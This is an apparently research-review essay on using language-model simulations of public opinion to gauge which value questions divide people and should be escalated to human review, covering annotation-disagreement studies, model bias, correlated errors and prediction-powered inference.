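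The human figures may also contain small errors. The study's summary statistics list a minimum of −2 on scales that start at 0 or 1, so codes for missing answers may have been left in the data. Because the survey ran from 2017 to 2022, the model may have learned the published results before the test.

The researchers halved the cost, from about $604 to $302, by putting the whole questionnaire into a single request for each persona instead of splitting it into several. The rank correlation was almost the same, at 0.89, and the personas again all gave the same answer on benefit fraud.

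### Predicting where raters split

Most of the other evidence comes from annotation, in which people label texts, for instance by marking whether a post contains hate speech. Several people usually label each text, so researchers can check whether a model predicts where they disagreed.

Ni and colleagues did this with five datasets. One covered hate speech, another covered which chatbot replies people found more helpful, and the other three covered whether a post expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotions. The researchers tested 60 set-ups, which differed in model size, how the model reasoned, whether the prompt contained examples and how the model expressed its prediction. In half, the model estimated the percentage of raters who would say yes. In the rest, it gave the most likely label ten times, and the researchers counted the answers.

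Stated percentages had a higher variance correlation than repeated sampling in 95 percent of comparisons. They were also closer to the human distribution in 92.5 percent of comparisons on randomly chosen texts and in 98.3 percent on texts that had strongly divided the raters. Repeated sampling was better only at predicting which label the majority chose. Jang and colleagues found that described distributions were closer to survey results than persona sampling was, and these results suggest that stated percentages also rank questions more accurately by how divided people are.

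Even so, the predictions were weak. Without further training, the best correlation between predicted and human variance ranged from 0.18 on ambiguous emotions to 0.46 on hate speech. Squaring 0.46 gives 0.21, so predicted disagreement accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in human disagreement.

Some of this weakness comes from the human data. Ni and colleagues used texts with more than three labels each, but a handful of raters can easily agree by chance. If 20 percent of all potential raters would dissent, five random raters will be unanimous about a third of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.33). This limits how well any model can score. In a dataset with five raters per text, where 5 percent of potential raters would dissent on half of the texts and 40 percent on the rest, a model that predicted these percentages exactly would have a variance correlation of only about 0.74.

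Chance can't explain all of it, because other models did better on some of the same texts. Small language models that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels reached correlations of 0.55 on hate speech and 0.53 on negative emotions, compared with 0.46 and 0.44 for the best prompted models. On the helpfulness of chatbot replies, though, the trained models' correlations were close to zero, while the best prompted model reached 0.23.

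Ni and colleagues also tested the effect of training on problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code. They compared the DeepSeek-R1 series, which had this training, with models built on the same base but tuned to human preferences. On the texts that divided raters most, the R1 models made better predictions in only 18 percent of comparisons. On randomly chosen texts, the two groups did not differ significantly in variance correlation.

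Asking the preference-tuned models to reason step by step improved their predictions on the most divided texts in 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. But making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped. The researchers read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model disagreed and found a possible reason. In 85 percent of them, the R1 model's reasoning focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as something everyone would apply the same way, while the preference-tuned model's reasoning covered how people's backgrounds might differ.

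All the models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may be different now. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a model better at mathematics is also better at recognising disagreement. In the same study, larger models generally predicted disagreement better but tended to do worse on negative emotions.

### Five moderators from one model

A gauge could also look for disagreement between copies of a model without asking any of them to predict what people think. Wawer and Chudziak tried this on content moderation in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*. They gave 600 posts to five copies of DeepSeek-V3, each instructed to emphasise one concern: preventing harm, understanding context, community norms, free expression or legal standards. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove each post and explained why.

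The researchers then compared two ways to choose posts for human review. One used raw divergence, or how much the five explanations differed in content. The other sorted posts into four categories by whether the explanations were similar and whether the verdicts agreed, and sent every post with differing verdicts to human reviewers.

The second method had an F1-score of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for raw divergence. Raw divergence caught 92 percent of the contested posts (its recall). Wawer and Chudziak note that an operator may prefer raw divergence when missing a contested post is worse than reviewing too many settled ones.

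Both methods sent most of the posts to people. The verdicts differed on 446 of the 600 posts, or 74 percent. The sample contained 200 posts with high human disagreement, and if these are the ones that counted as contested, an F1-score of 0.55 means that the method caught about 178 of them. Raw divergence would have caught 183, but by flagging about 530 posts. Sending all 600 posts to people would also give an F1-score of 0.50:

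F1 = 2 × 200 / (600 + 200) = 0.50.

By that measure, raw divergence was no better than having no gauge at all, and the other method was only slightly better.

Wawer and Chudziak also proposed a way to recognise disputes about values. If the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, they presumably understood the post the same way but weighed the considerations differently. The researchers expected such posts to divide people most. Human disagreement averaged 0.81 on these posts, not significantly higher than the 0.76 on posts where both the reasons and the verdicts differed. It was about 0.40 where the verdicts agreed.

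Wawer and Chudziak (2026) got better results from a larger test in *Knowing When to Escalate*. They used GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, on 1,000 posts and counted the quarter with the most human disagreement as contested. Combining reasons and verdicts gave an F1-score of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for raw divergence and 0.50 for the split in verdicts alone. Labeling every post contested would have scored 0.40. The combined score's correlation with human disagreement was still modest at 0.41, close to the 0.38 for raw divergence.

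The five perspectives test whether a verdict depends on which concern comes first. They do not simulate the public, since nobody chose them to match the share of people who hold each view. Wawer and Chudziak similarly interpret disagreement between the copies as sensitivity to the perspective in the prompt, not as proof that people's values conflict.

### Other signs of a dispute

Models may disagree with each other about a text for the same reasons people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students in political science label the same texts in 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerned gun control. They measured disagreement between the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that said yes. This ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

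In the seven tasks with the more reliable human labels, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the students agreed and 0.250 where they didn't. The other seven tasks were similar, at 0.085 and 0.239. But the models mostly agreed even on the texts that divided the students, since a split of 11 models to 2 already gives a score of 0.26. An operator who looked only for even splits would miss most of these disputes. Models may also share errors and so agree on a wrong answer.

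He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of signal in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* to decide what experts should read. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, and experts then gave labels and reasons for cases on which the models strongly disagreed. Models matched the experts' labels 64.9 percent of the time with instructions revised in this way, and 57.8 percent with instructions that experts had developed over six months. In an earlier test, He and colleagues found that agreement depended more on which model did the labelling than on which expert persona it was given. Using several models may therefore reveal more disagreement than giving one model several personas.

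A single model's inconsistency may also be a sign that people are divided. Moore, Deshpande and Yang reported in 2024 that models answered less consistently on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Nakamura and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt affected most models' labels more on texts that divided the students. But inconsistency is a weaker sign than disagreement between perspectives. In the larger test by Wawer and Chudziak, asking one copy of the model ten times gave a correlation of 0.31 with human disagreement, and asking it how confident it was gave 0.26.

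Ni and colleagues use a 60–40 split to illustrate another reason confidence is a poor substitute for predicted disagreement. A model can be certain, and right, about which label the majority will choose, but that certainty gives no information about the 40 percent who disagree.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that models reason for longer on moderation decisions that people find difficult, and suggests using reasoning length to select cases for human review. Reasoning length measures difficulty more directly than disagreement, since people might think for a long time about a complicated case and still reach the same verdict.

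An operator might also watch for neutral answers, assuming that a model declines to take sides when a question is contested. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 900 questions on which people disagree. One source was SCRUPLES, a 2021 dataset of stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved acceptably. Another early dataset of this kind, Apple's DELPHI from 2023, contains Quora questions labeled by how controversial they are.

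The models were mostly neutral when they answered the questions themselves and could choose "debatable". When they judged two written arguments for opposite answers, they usually picked a winner instead of calling a tie. GPT-4o also often chose one of the answers in an initial test without an explicit neutral option. The same model can therefore treat a question as open or settled depending on its role and the wording of the prompt.

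These results don't show whether we can use a model's neutral answers to tell divided questions from settled ones, because the benchmark contains only questions that its makers consider divided. A model that called everything debatable, including whether theft is wrong, would get a perfect score. Radharapu and colleagues also acknowledge that people may dispute whether a question belongs on such a list, for example whether Adam and Eve were historical figures.

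### Disputes about labels and disputes about values

Raters often disagree because a text or an instruction is unclear, and clarifying it can end the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a task that asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three student raters rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students.

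Clearer instructions wouldn't settle a dispute about values in the same way. Two people who have read the same precise definition of assisted dying can still disagree about whether the law should allow it.

A signal that works on annotation may therefore fail on value questions in two ways. It could miss disputes over clearly worded questions, such as whether the state should execute murderers. It could also mistake a settled question for a divided one because the wording is vague. If a survey asks whether it is wrong to take something that isn't yours, some people may think of theft and others of borrowing a neighbour's ladder. Their answers would differ even if they all condemned theft.

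The results on hate speech probably carry over to value questions better than those on political texts. Whether a website should remove an insulting post is partly a question of values, because it depends on how much weight a person gives to free expression and to preventing harm. But it also depends on what the writer meant and what the rules say. The raters' disagreement combines all of these, so a correlation of 0.41 with it doesn't show how well the signal tracks disagreement over values. The four categories that Wawer and Chudziak proposed might help separate these sources, but human labels alone can't confirm this, because a misunderstanding and a conflict of values can produce the same split.

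An operator could borrow Nakamura and colleagues' method. When a small group disagrees about a value question, the operator can define the terms, state the relevant facts and ask again. If the group then agrees, the first split probably came from the wording or a factual mistake. If it remains divided, the question is a better candidate for escalation.

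## Is it circular to let a model decide where it should defer?

A gauge is supposed to stop an AI system from answering alone on questions that divide people. If the same model both answers the questions and simulates the public, the gauge may share the faults it is meant to catch. Suppose training has made a model firmly believe that the law should allow assisted dying, and also estimate that nearly everyone agrees. The gauge then scores the question as settled, and the system gives an answer that people should have had the chance to review.

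The charge of circularity can be written as an argument:

1. The same training shapes a model's own answer to a question and its estimate of how other people would answer.
2. When the model's own answer is firm, it overestimates how many people share it.
3. Overestimating agreement makes a divided public look united.
4. The gauge is therefore most likely to miss a dispute where the model has a firm view that many people reject.

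Variance compression could make a gauge miss disputes whatever the model's own view is. Circularity would be a more serious problem, because the missed disputes would cluster where the model disagrees with people.

### When does a biased estimate hide a dispute?

Let d be the share of people who reject the model's view, and let λ measure how strongly that view pulls the model's estimate, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model expects everyone to agree with it). In the simplest case,

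estimated dissent = (1 − λ) × d.

The size of the pull matters more than whether there is one. With a threshold of 20 percent, the gauge misses a dispute when the estimated dissent is lower than that. If λ is 0.1, it misses only disputes in which 20 to 22 percent of people reject the model's view, but if λ is 0.5, it misses those in which up to 40 percent do.

A moderate pull can even help when few people share the model's view. If 90 percent of people reject the view and λ is 0.5, the gauge estimates dissent at 45 percent and escalates the question. An unbiased gauge would correctly show that 90 percent of the public agree, so the system would answer by itself, possibly with the view they reject. To prevent this, an operator has to check which side the simulated majority is on, as well as how large it is, and escalate when the system's own answer differs from the majority's.

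### Do a model's views affect its picture of the public?

Some evidence suggests that a language model's own leanings affect the opinions of the people it simulates. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted mathematical models to simulated discussions between language models. Most of the improvement in fit came from adding a term for the language model's bias, while tying each participant to its initial opinion did not help. The researchers suggest that training may push language models toward one position on health misinformation, whatever opinion they start with. But they caution that the bias term could also reflect the prompts or the way they measured opinions.

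The bias can also be away from firm views. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated people leaned toward neutrality and changed their beliefs more readily than real people did. This supports the claim that the model shapes the simulated public, but not the claim that it attributes its own firm opinions to people.

Models have also made similar errors when asked to predict opinion without personas. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used predictions from the 2024 US presidential campaign, when researchers asked models almost daily what percentage of voters would have a favourable opinion of each candidate. All nine model set-ups overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably, typically by 10 to 15 points, and internet access did not reliably help. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put the figure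 well above 80 percent, when polls showed that favourable and unfavourable views of her were about equally common. Using those two models' predictions, a gauge with a threshold of 20 percent would have treated opinion of Harris as settled.

Parikh and colleagues cite other work that found partisan preferences in models, so the models' own views may have skewed their predictions. But the training text may also have portrayed Harris as more popular than polls did, which would produce the same error even if the models' own views had no effect. Some models refused to make predictions, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Donald Trump. An operator would need a rule for refusals, since they give no score.

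### Holding a view and knowing what others think

The main reply to the charge is that having an opinion is different from knowing how common it is. A lifelong vegetarian can know that most people eat meat. Similarly, a model may be able to describe opinions it would never give as its own.

People don't entirely separate the two, however. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how many others would make the same choice as they would, a tendency called the false consensus effect. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested four language models for this effect with stories from a 1977 psychology experiment. In one, a student chooses whether to write a term paper alone or in a team. In another, a driver decides whether to pay a speeding fine or contest it.

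The researchers had each model answer as 40 invented students. They told the model which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimate of support for an option was when it was told it had chosen that option rather than the other. The human figures come from the 1977 experiment.

| | Term paper | Supermarket | Traffic ticket | Space research | Average |
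|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 7.5 |
| Mixtral | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 13.5 |
| People | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 19.3 |

The effect is usually smaller in models than in people. If these shifts measure the pull of a model's own view, λ averages between 0.08 and 0.14. At 0.14, a gauge with a 20 percent threshold would miss disputes with up to 23 percent dissent. But λ reaches about 0.4 in Mixtral's answers to the supermarket story, and at that level the gauge would miss disputes in which up to a third of people dissent.

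The traffic ticket story supports the main reply, because both models consistently chose one option while estimating that most people would choose the other. When GPT-4 was free to choose, it contested the fine in the role of each of the 40 students. Even after the researchers told it that it had chosen to contest, it estimated that 60 percent of people would pay. LLaMA 2 also contested the fine every time, and estimated that 70 percent would pay.

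None of this tests the effect of an opinion that a model acquired in training, because the researchers assigned the choices. When they added arguments against the assigned choice to the supermarket story, the shift reversed in all four models, which suggests that the estimates depend partly on the prompt's contents. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and the stories concern everyday decisions more than contested values.

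The errors in Pew's test of digital twins don't clearly support the charge either. The average error was smaller for Democrats (13.6 points, according to Smith and colleagues) than for Republicans, as one would expect if the model leaned toward the Democrats. But the twins also exaggerated Republicans' approval of President Trump, which stereotyping explains better than the model projecting its own view onto them.

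### An experiment that would test the charge

A direct test would compare errors in predicted division with the strength of the model's own stance. Researchers would choose several hundred questions with recent human answers, preferably ones first asked after the model's training data ended. For each question, they would record three numbers:

- h, the minority share among people,
- ĥ, the minority share that the model predicts, and
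- s = |2q − 1|, the strength of the model's own stance, where q is the probability that it answers yes when it speaks for itself. This runs from 0 for no lean to 1 for a completely firm answer.

They would then fit the regression

h − ĥ = a + b × s + c × h.

If b is clearly above zero, the gauge understates disagreement more when the model has a firmer view, as the charge predicts. The regression needs the last term because a model probably has its firmest views on questions such as slavery, where people hardly disagree and the gauge can't understate disagreement by much. Without that term, these easy questions could hide a harmful effect of the model's views on the gauge.

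Suppose three questions each divide people 60 to 40, and the model's stance is weak on the first, moderate on the second and very firm on the third. If the model predicted minority shares of 38, 25 and 8 percent, that would support the charge of circularity, because its estimates of disagreement would shrink as its stance got firmer. If it predicted 22, 19 and 21 percent, it would underestimate disagreement on all three questions, but the error would show no link to its own stance.

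The researchers should also check whether the model overestimates support for its own side. To identify that side, they would have to leave out any neutral option, since models often choose one when they can, as they did on the benchmark of questions without a consensus. Even a clear link between the model's stance and its error would not prove that the stance causes the error, because the same one-sided text could produce both. To test for causation, researchers could train two copies of a model to hold opposite views on a question, without giving either copy information about what the public thinks, and compare their estimates.

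A brief search found no study that has done this. Choi and colleagues come closest, and their results suggest a modest pull that varies greatly between questions.

### Would a second model help?

An operator could use one model to answer questions and another, from a different company, to simulate the public. The first model would then no longer be checking its own answers, but this helps only if the second model doesn't make the same errors. Suppose each model misses 30 percent of disputes. If their errors are independent, both miss 9 percent. If the second model misses 70 percent of the disputes the first one misses, both miss 21 percent.

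On factual questions, models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while random picks among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In another comparison, of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing an older model with a better one may therefore make the second opinion less independent.

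Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A second model that checks an answer about public opinion could fail in the same way.

They then simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview at all. With different language models, about 20 percent got none. Similarly, all the models in a gauge may miss some of the same disputes, even if more models are added.

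A related claim is that different models give similar answers even when there is no correct one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended prompts and measured how similar their responses were in meaning. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, many models compared it to a river. The paper warns that combining models may not produce true diversity.

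But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that two responses to the same prompt will look fairly similar even when they express different ideas. In their tests, 20 to 32 percent of such pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues use as a sign of repetition. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues also found rivers in 80.5 percent of the time metaphors they collected, along with many less common comparisons. They leave open whether the "hivemind" is real, partly because nobody collected human responses for comparison.

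Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each of a set of responses, and found that models' ratings matched the human ratings less well on responses people disagreed about. If the same is true of value questions, a second model used as a gauge would be least reliable on the questions the operator needs it for.

Evidence about opinions themselves is mixed. All nine set-ups in the study by Parikh and colleagues overestimated Harris's popularity, but the two models that Pew compared were accurate on different questions. An operator who escalated whenever either model's answers showed division would have caught all four disputes in the earlier comparison, but would also have had more false alarms elsewhere.

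Models from different companies can also share a bias. *OptimismBench* (2026) had 16 models from eight companies estimate probabilities, and found that 14 were too optimistic and two were too pessimistic. The bias disappeared when the prompt stated the correct probability. The models were forecasting events rather than opinion, but the result suggests that real figures would correct a shared bias better than a second model would.

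### Who benefits when a question looks settled?

Even if the model has no bias, the developer may have an interest in the result. Escalation costs the developer money and slows its product, while a missed dispute mostly harms other people. Under the earlier cost rule, F / (F + M), the threshold is 10 percent if a missed dispute (M) is nine times as bad as a false alarm (F). But if the developer bears the full burden of false alarms and only a tenth of the burden of missed disputes, the best threshold for the developer is 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53 percent.

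In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, those that the gauge flagged had a 50 percent chance of being contested, so a developer with a threshold of 53 percent would escalate none of them. A developer could avoid escalation openly, by raising the threshold, or less visibly, by choosing personas and wordings that produce more agreement. Bad publicity could lead a developer to escalate more questions instead, since it may lose customers if its model takes sides on abortion.

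No gauge is known to have been deployed, so there is no record of how developers would behave. The closest case found involves the sponsor of a simulated poll. In March 2026, Heartland Forward (2026), an Arkansas nonprofit campaigning to reduce maternal deaths, announced "a rare and powerful national consensus" for reform. Its evidence came from Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI. Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports 78.8 percent support for more federal funding, 79.2 percent for paid maternity leave and 75.7 percent for longer Medicaid coverage after birth.

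With a threshold of 20 percent, a gauge would score all three policies as contested, since more than a fifth of the simulated public did not support them. Heartland Forward could call the same figures a consensus because nobody had defined consensus in advance. Support may still have been broad, as the simulation indicated. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that a July poll of 1,001 registered voters for the same campaign found at least 80 percent support for 13 of 15 proposals. But the poll used different questions, so it doesn't test the simulated percentages.

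### Model-written answers in human data

An operator would normally check a model's estimates of public division against human surveys, but some survey answers now come from models. Mother Jones reports that Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth government professor, built AI programs that evaded the tools researchers use to detect them. He later found that at least 4 percent of the responses on a major survey platform did not come from humans.

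If the fake respondents answer as the simulated public does, they make the gauge look more accurate than it is. When a share c of survey answers is fake,

measured error = (1 − c) × true error.

Suppose the real minority share is 40 percent and the gauge's estimate is 10 percent. If 4 percent of the survey's answers are fake and split the way the gauge predicts, the survey shows a minority of 38.8 percent. The gauge then appears to be off by 28.8 points instead of 30, which is a small distortion. If half the answers were fake, the error would appear to be only 15 points. Westwood thinks that surveys from organisations such as Pew and YouGov are probably still free of AI answers. Pew recruits people through randomly chosen home addresses, which makes it harder for programs to join.

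Model-written text can also affect the gauge through training. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a test in which a model improved posts that people had written. The edited posts leaned more in favour of the topic under discussion, except on atheism. If people publish such posts under their own names, later models will learn from them as human opinion. Those models' estimates of what people think could then partly reflect the earlier model's lean.

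News stories about simulated polls can also introduce circularity. In *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), Axios reported Aaru's simulated support for the three policies as "Heartland's data", without mentioning the simulation. A model trained on that story could later repeat the figures as real survey results. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that replacing human answers with AI ones could, in the extreme, disconnect public opinion research from the people it is supposed to represent.

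### A poll that consults nobody

Axios had reported another of Aaru's results twelve days earlier. *Olivia Walton* (2026), its interview with the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health centre, mentioned findings that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Axios did not at first explain how Aaru had produced them, but later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm. The simulated figures were 52.6 percent for physicians and 52.1 percent for nurses. An error of 3 points, far below the average error in Pew's test, could turn either majority into a minority.

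Leif Weatherby, director of the Digital Theory Lab, and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the episode to argue against simulated polls in a New York Times essay. The Straits Times reprinted it as *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*. They doubt that the simulations are accurate, but their main objection would apply even to accurate ones. They argue that public opinion matters in a democracy because it is what people actually believe, and no one took part in Aaru's poll. In their view, it is therefore false to report from that poll that most people trust their doctors.

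Weatherby and Recht acknowledge that human polls also depend on statistical models. In 2016, the New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw election data, and their results differed by up to 5 points because they adjusted the data differently. But those pollsters began with answers from voters, while a simulated poll can be run without asking anyone the question.

In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), Recht distinguishes measurement from forecasting. A measurement must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, whereas a forecast predicts an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Forecasting an election doesn't require interviewing voters, and Recht considers language models excellent at prediction. He is much less convinced that they can measure opinion, and he thinks it is unclear exactly what human polls measure.

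Given this distinction, an operator could defend the gauge as a forecast of how a human poll would turn out. The operator could report that "a simulation predicts that about 40 percent of people would object," which a later poll could confirm or refute. Reporting that "forty percent of people object" would present the forecast as a measurement, which is the mistake in the Axios story.

The gauge also has a narrower purpose than Aaru's poll. It is used to decide whether the system should ask people if the law should allow euthanasia, not to answer that question itself. When the system does take a question to people, this is a good answer to Weatherby and Recht, since real people then decide.

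It is less convincing for questions that the gauge scores as settled. The system answers those itself, after consulting only a simulated public. People who would have objected may never learn that the question came up, so they may have no chance to correct the forecast that left them out. Occasional checks with real respondents would reduce this problem, but only for the questions that someone chose to check.

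The objection is more serious when the gauge replaces consultation that already happens. A hospital that normally asks its patients and staff about a new policy would consult fewer people if it let a simulated poll decide when to ask them, but an assistant that already answers value questions without consulting anyone would consult more people if it used a gauge.

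## How many real people must still be asked?

An operator who doubts a simulated poll can ask a small random sample of people instead. If 30 percent of the public hold the minority view, the share found in a sample of 100 has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046,

or 4.6 points. That is often enough to tell a divided question from a settled one. The table shows how often small samples give the wrong verdict when the threshold for the minority share is 20 percent.

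| People asked | Real minority of 30%, scored as settled | Real minority of 10%, scored as contested |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9% | 10% |
| 50 | 4% | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.2% |

The digital twins in the Pew Research Center's test were off by 12.4 points on average. A random sample of nine people has about the same average error when the true share is 30 percent. The comparison is rough because Pew's average covers answers ranging from unpopular to popular.

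A sample of 100 people is too small when the minority's real share is close to the 20 percent cutoff. If the real share is 22 percent, about a quarter of such samples will put it below 20 percent, and classifying the question correctly 95 percent of the time would take about 1,200 people. A sample of 100 is also too small to measure differences between groups. With 50 people from each of two parties, the estimated gap between the parties has a standard error of about 9 points.

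Human answers also cost far more than simulated ones. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, put the cost of a typical survey response at several dollars. Nautilus mentions a study that spent $2,125 on simulated participants and estimated that human ones would have cost $375,000. At five dollars an answer, 100 answers cost $500, and a truly random sample costs more and usually takes weeks. A hospital can spend that much money and time on a policy it will keep for ten years. But an AI assistant can't wait weeks to reply to a user, and asking 100 people about each of 1,000 questions would cost $500,000.

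### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Simulated answers might still reduce the number of people an operator has to ask. A statistical method for this is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a poll, it works as follows:

1. Simulate the answers of many people, say 10,000, from profiles that represent the population.
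2. Put the question to a small random sample of real people, say 100.
3. Simulate those 100 people too, from their profiles alone.
4. Subtract the simulated average for the 100 from their real average, and add the difference to the average from the first step.

In an invented example, 12 percent of 10,000 simulated people object to assisted dying. Of the 100 real people surveyed, 31 object, but 13 of their simulated counterparts do. The simulation is 18 points too low for this sample, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 18, or 30 percent.

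The correction works on average however biased the model is, as long as the people asked are a random sample of the population that the profiles represent. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the human answers used to correct them. If an operator fine-tuned the model on the 100 answers and then corrected it with the same answers, the model's errors would look smaller than they are.

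An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and a poor simulation can make it less precise than the human answers alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = ȳ + λ × (f̄ₗ − f̄ₛ).

Here ȳ is the average real answer, f̄ₗ is the average simulated answer in the large set, and f̄ₛ is the average simulated answer for the people in the sample. At λ = 1 this is the four-step method, and at λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. If the large set is unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

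[Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n,

where y is a person's real answer, f is the simulated one and n is the number of people asked. The best weight is λ = Cov(y, f) / Var(f). Putting it into the formula gives

(1 − ρ²) × Var(y) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers. In effect, n people become worth n / (1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | What 100 people are worth |
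|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 278 |

At ρ = 0.4, the standard error in the first example falls from 4.6 to 4.2 points. If the simulation were instead used at full weight, and simulated and real answers had the same variance, asking 100 people would be only as precise as asking 83 without the simulation.

The gain depends on how well the model predicts which people disagree, rather than how many. If every simulated person gives the same answer, f̄ₗ and f̄ₛ are equal, and the estimate is just the human average. Variance compression therefore removes most of the benefit. In Wang's study of 30 European countries, the median correlation between real and simulated answers was at most 0.028. At that correlation, adding simulated answers to a survey of 100 people would improve the estimate less than surveying one more person.

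The method estimates averages, but an operator can also use it to gauge division. If the operator codes each option as 1 for people who chose it and 0 for everyone else, the average is that option's share. The operator can then correct every share and compute the variance or any other score from the results.

### How much the simulation has added

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) used prediction-powered inference to combine human participants' responses with model predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most as much information as 11,275 human decisions. It therefore took nearly 80 predicted decisions to add as much information as one human decision. When the formula above is adjusted for the limited number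 of predictions, this gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

Opinion surveys have shown smaller gains. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) corrected simulated answers to three survey questions, using 100 human answers to each. The questions were about people's diet, their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of decisions. The team simulated the answers with four small models, using two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning.

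Before correction, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 percent of the true value, depending on the method. Correcting them with the best weight reduced the error to about 3 to 5 percent. Most of that improvement came from the real people's answers, because 100 randomly chosen people would have given an unbiased estimate by themselves, and the average weight on the Supreme Court question was only 0.05.

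The simulation made answers from 100 real people as useful as answers from up to 114 on diet, but only 101 to 106 on the standard of living and 101 to 103 on the Supreme Court. Giving the simulation full weight made the 100 people's answers less useful on all three questions, equivalent in the worst case to answers from 27 people.

A correction calculated for the whole public can also make the estimate for a group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the overall correction to groups in the diet survey, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. In the earlier Sunday shopping example, the simulation estimated that 6 percent of the town objected instead of 30, because it was wrong about most churchgoers. The correct adjustment for the town is 24 points, but adding that to each group's estimate would give 44 percent among churchgoers, who all object,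 and 24 percent among the others, none of whom do.

Wei and Zhu (2026) ran a larger test in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, with 83 questions from two American surveys on opinion and health. Conventional statistical models trained on survey data made the samples as informative as samples about 7 to 12 percent larger. Language models added less, and gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health. But a language model may be the only option for a new question, because it needs only the wording, while models trained on earlier survey waves need past answers to the same question.

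Hullman and colleagues suggest that human behaviour may limit the gains, since people hold loosely connected opinions and change their answers when asked again. Like Cummins, they also ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to correct a simulation still need the simulation. Researchers who only want to gauge how divided the public is often don't need it. They can already classify most questions after asking 100 people, and a simulation that makes those answers as informative as 105 will rarely change the classification.

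Simulations may be more useful for deciding which questions to ask more people. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied how to divide a fixed budget for human answers among a survey's questions. Their measure of a question's difficulty, A, is the variance that remains after the best use of the simulation. If all questions matter equally and cost the same, the best number of people for each is proportional to √A, so a question with four times the difficulty gets twice as many people.

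In a test of this method on 133 questions from a 2024 election survey, the best weight on the simulation was zero for 40 questions. On polarised subjects such as Ukraine and Gaza, the model often gave nearly every simulated person the same answer. Adding the simulation while spreading real people evenly over the questions reduced the average squared error by only 1.5 percent. Moving people to the harder questions brought the total reduction to 10.5 percent.

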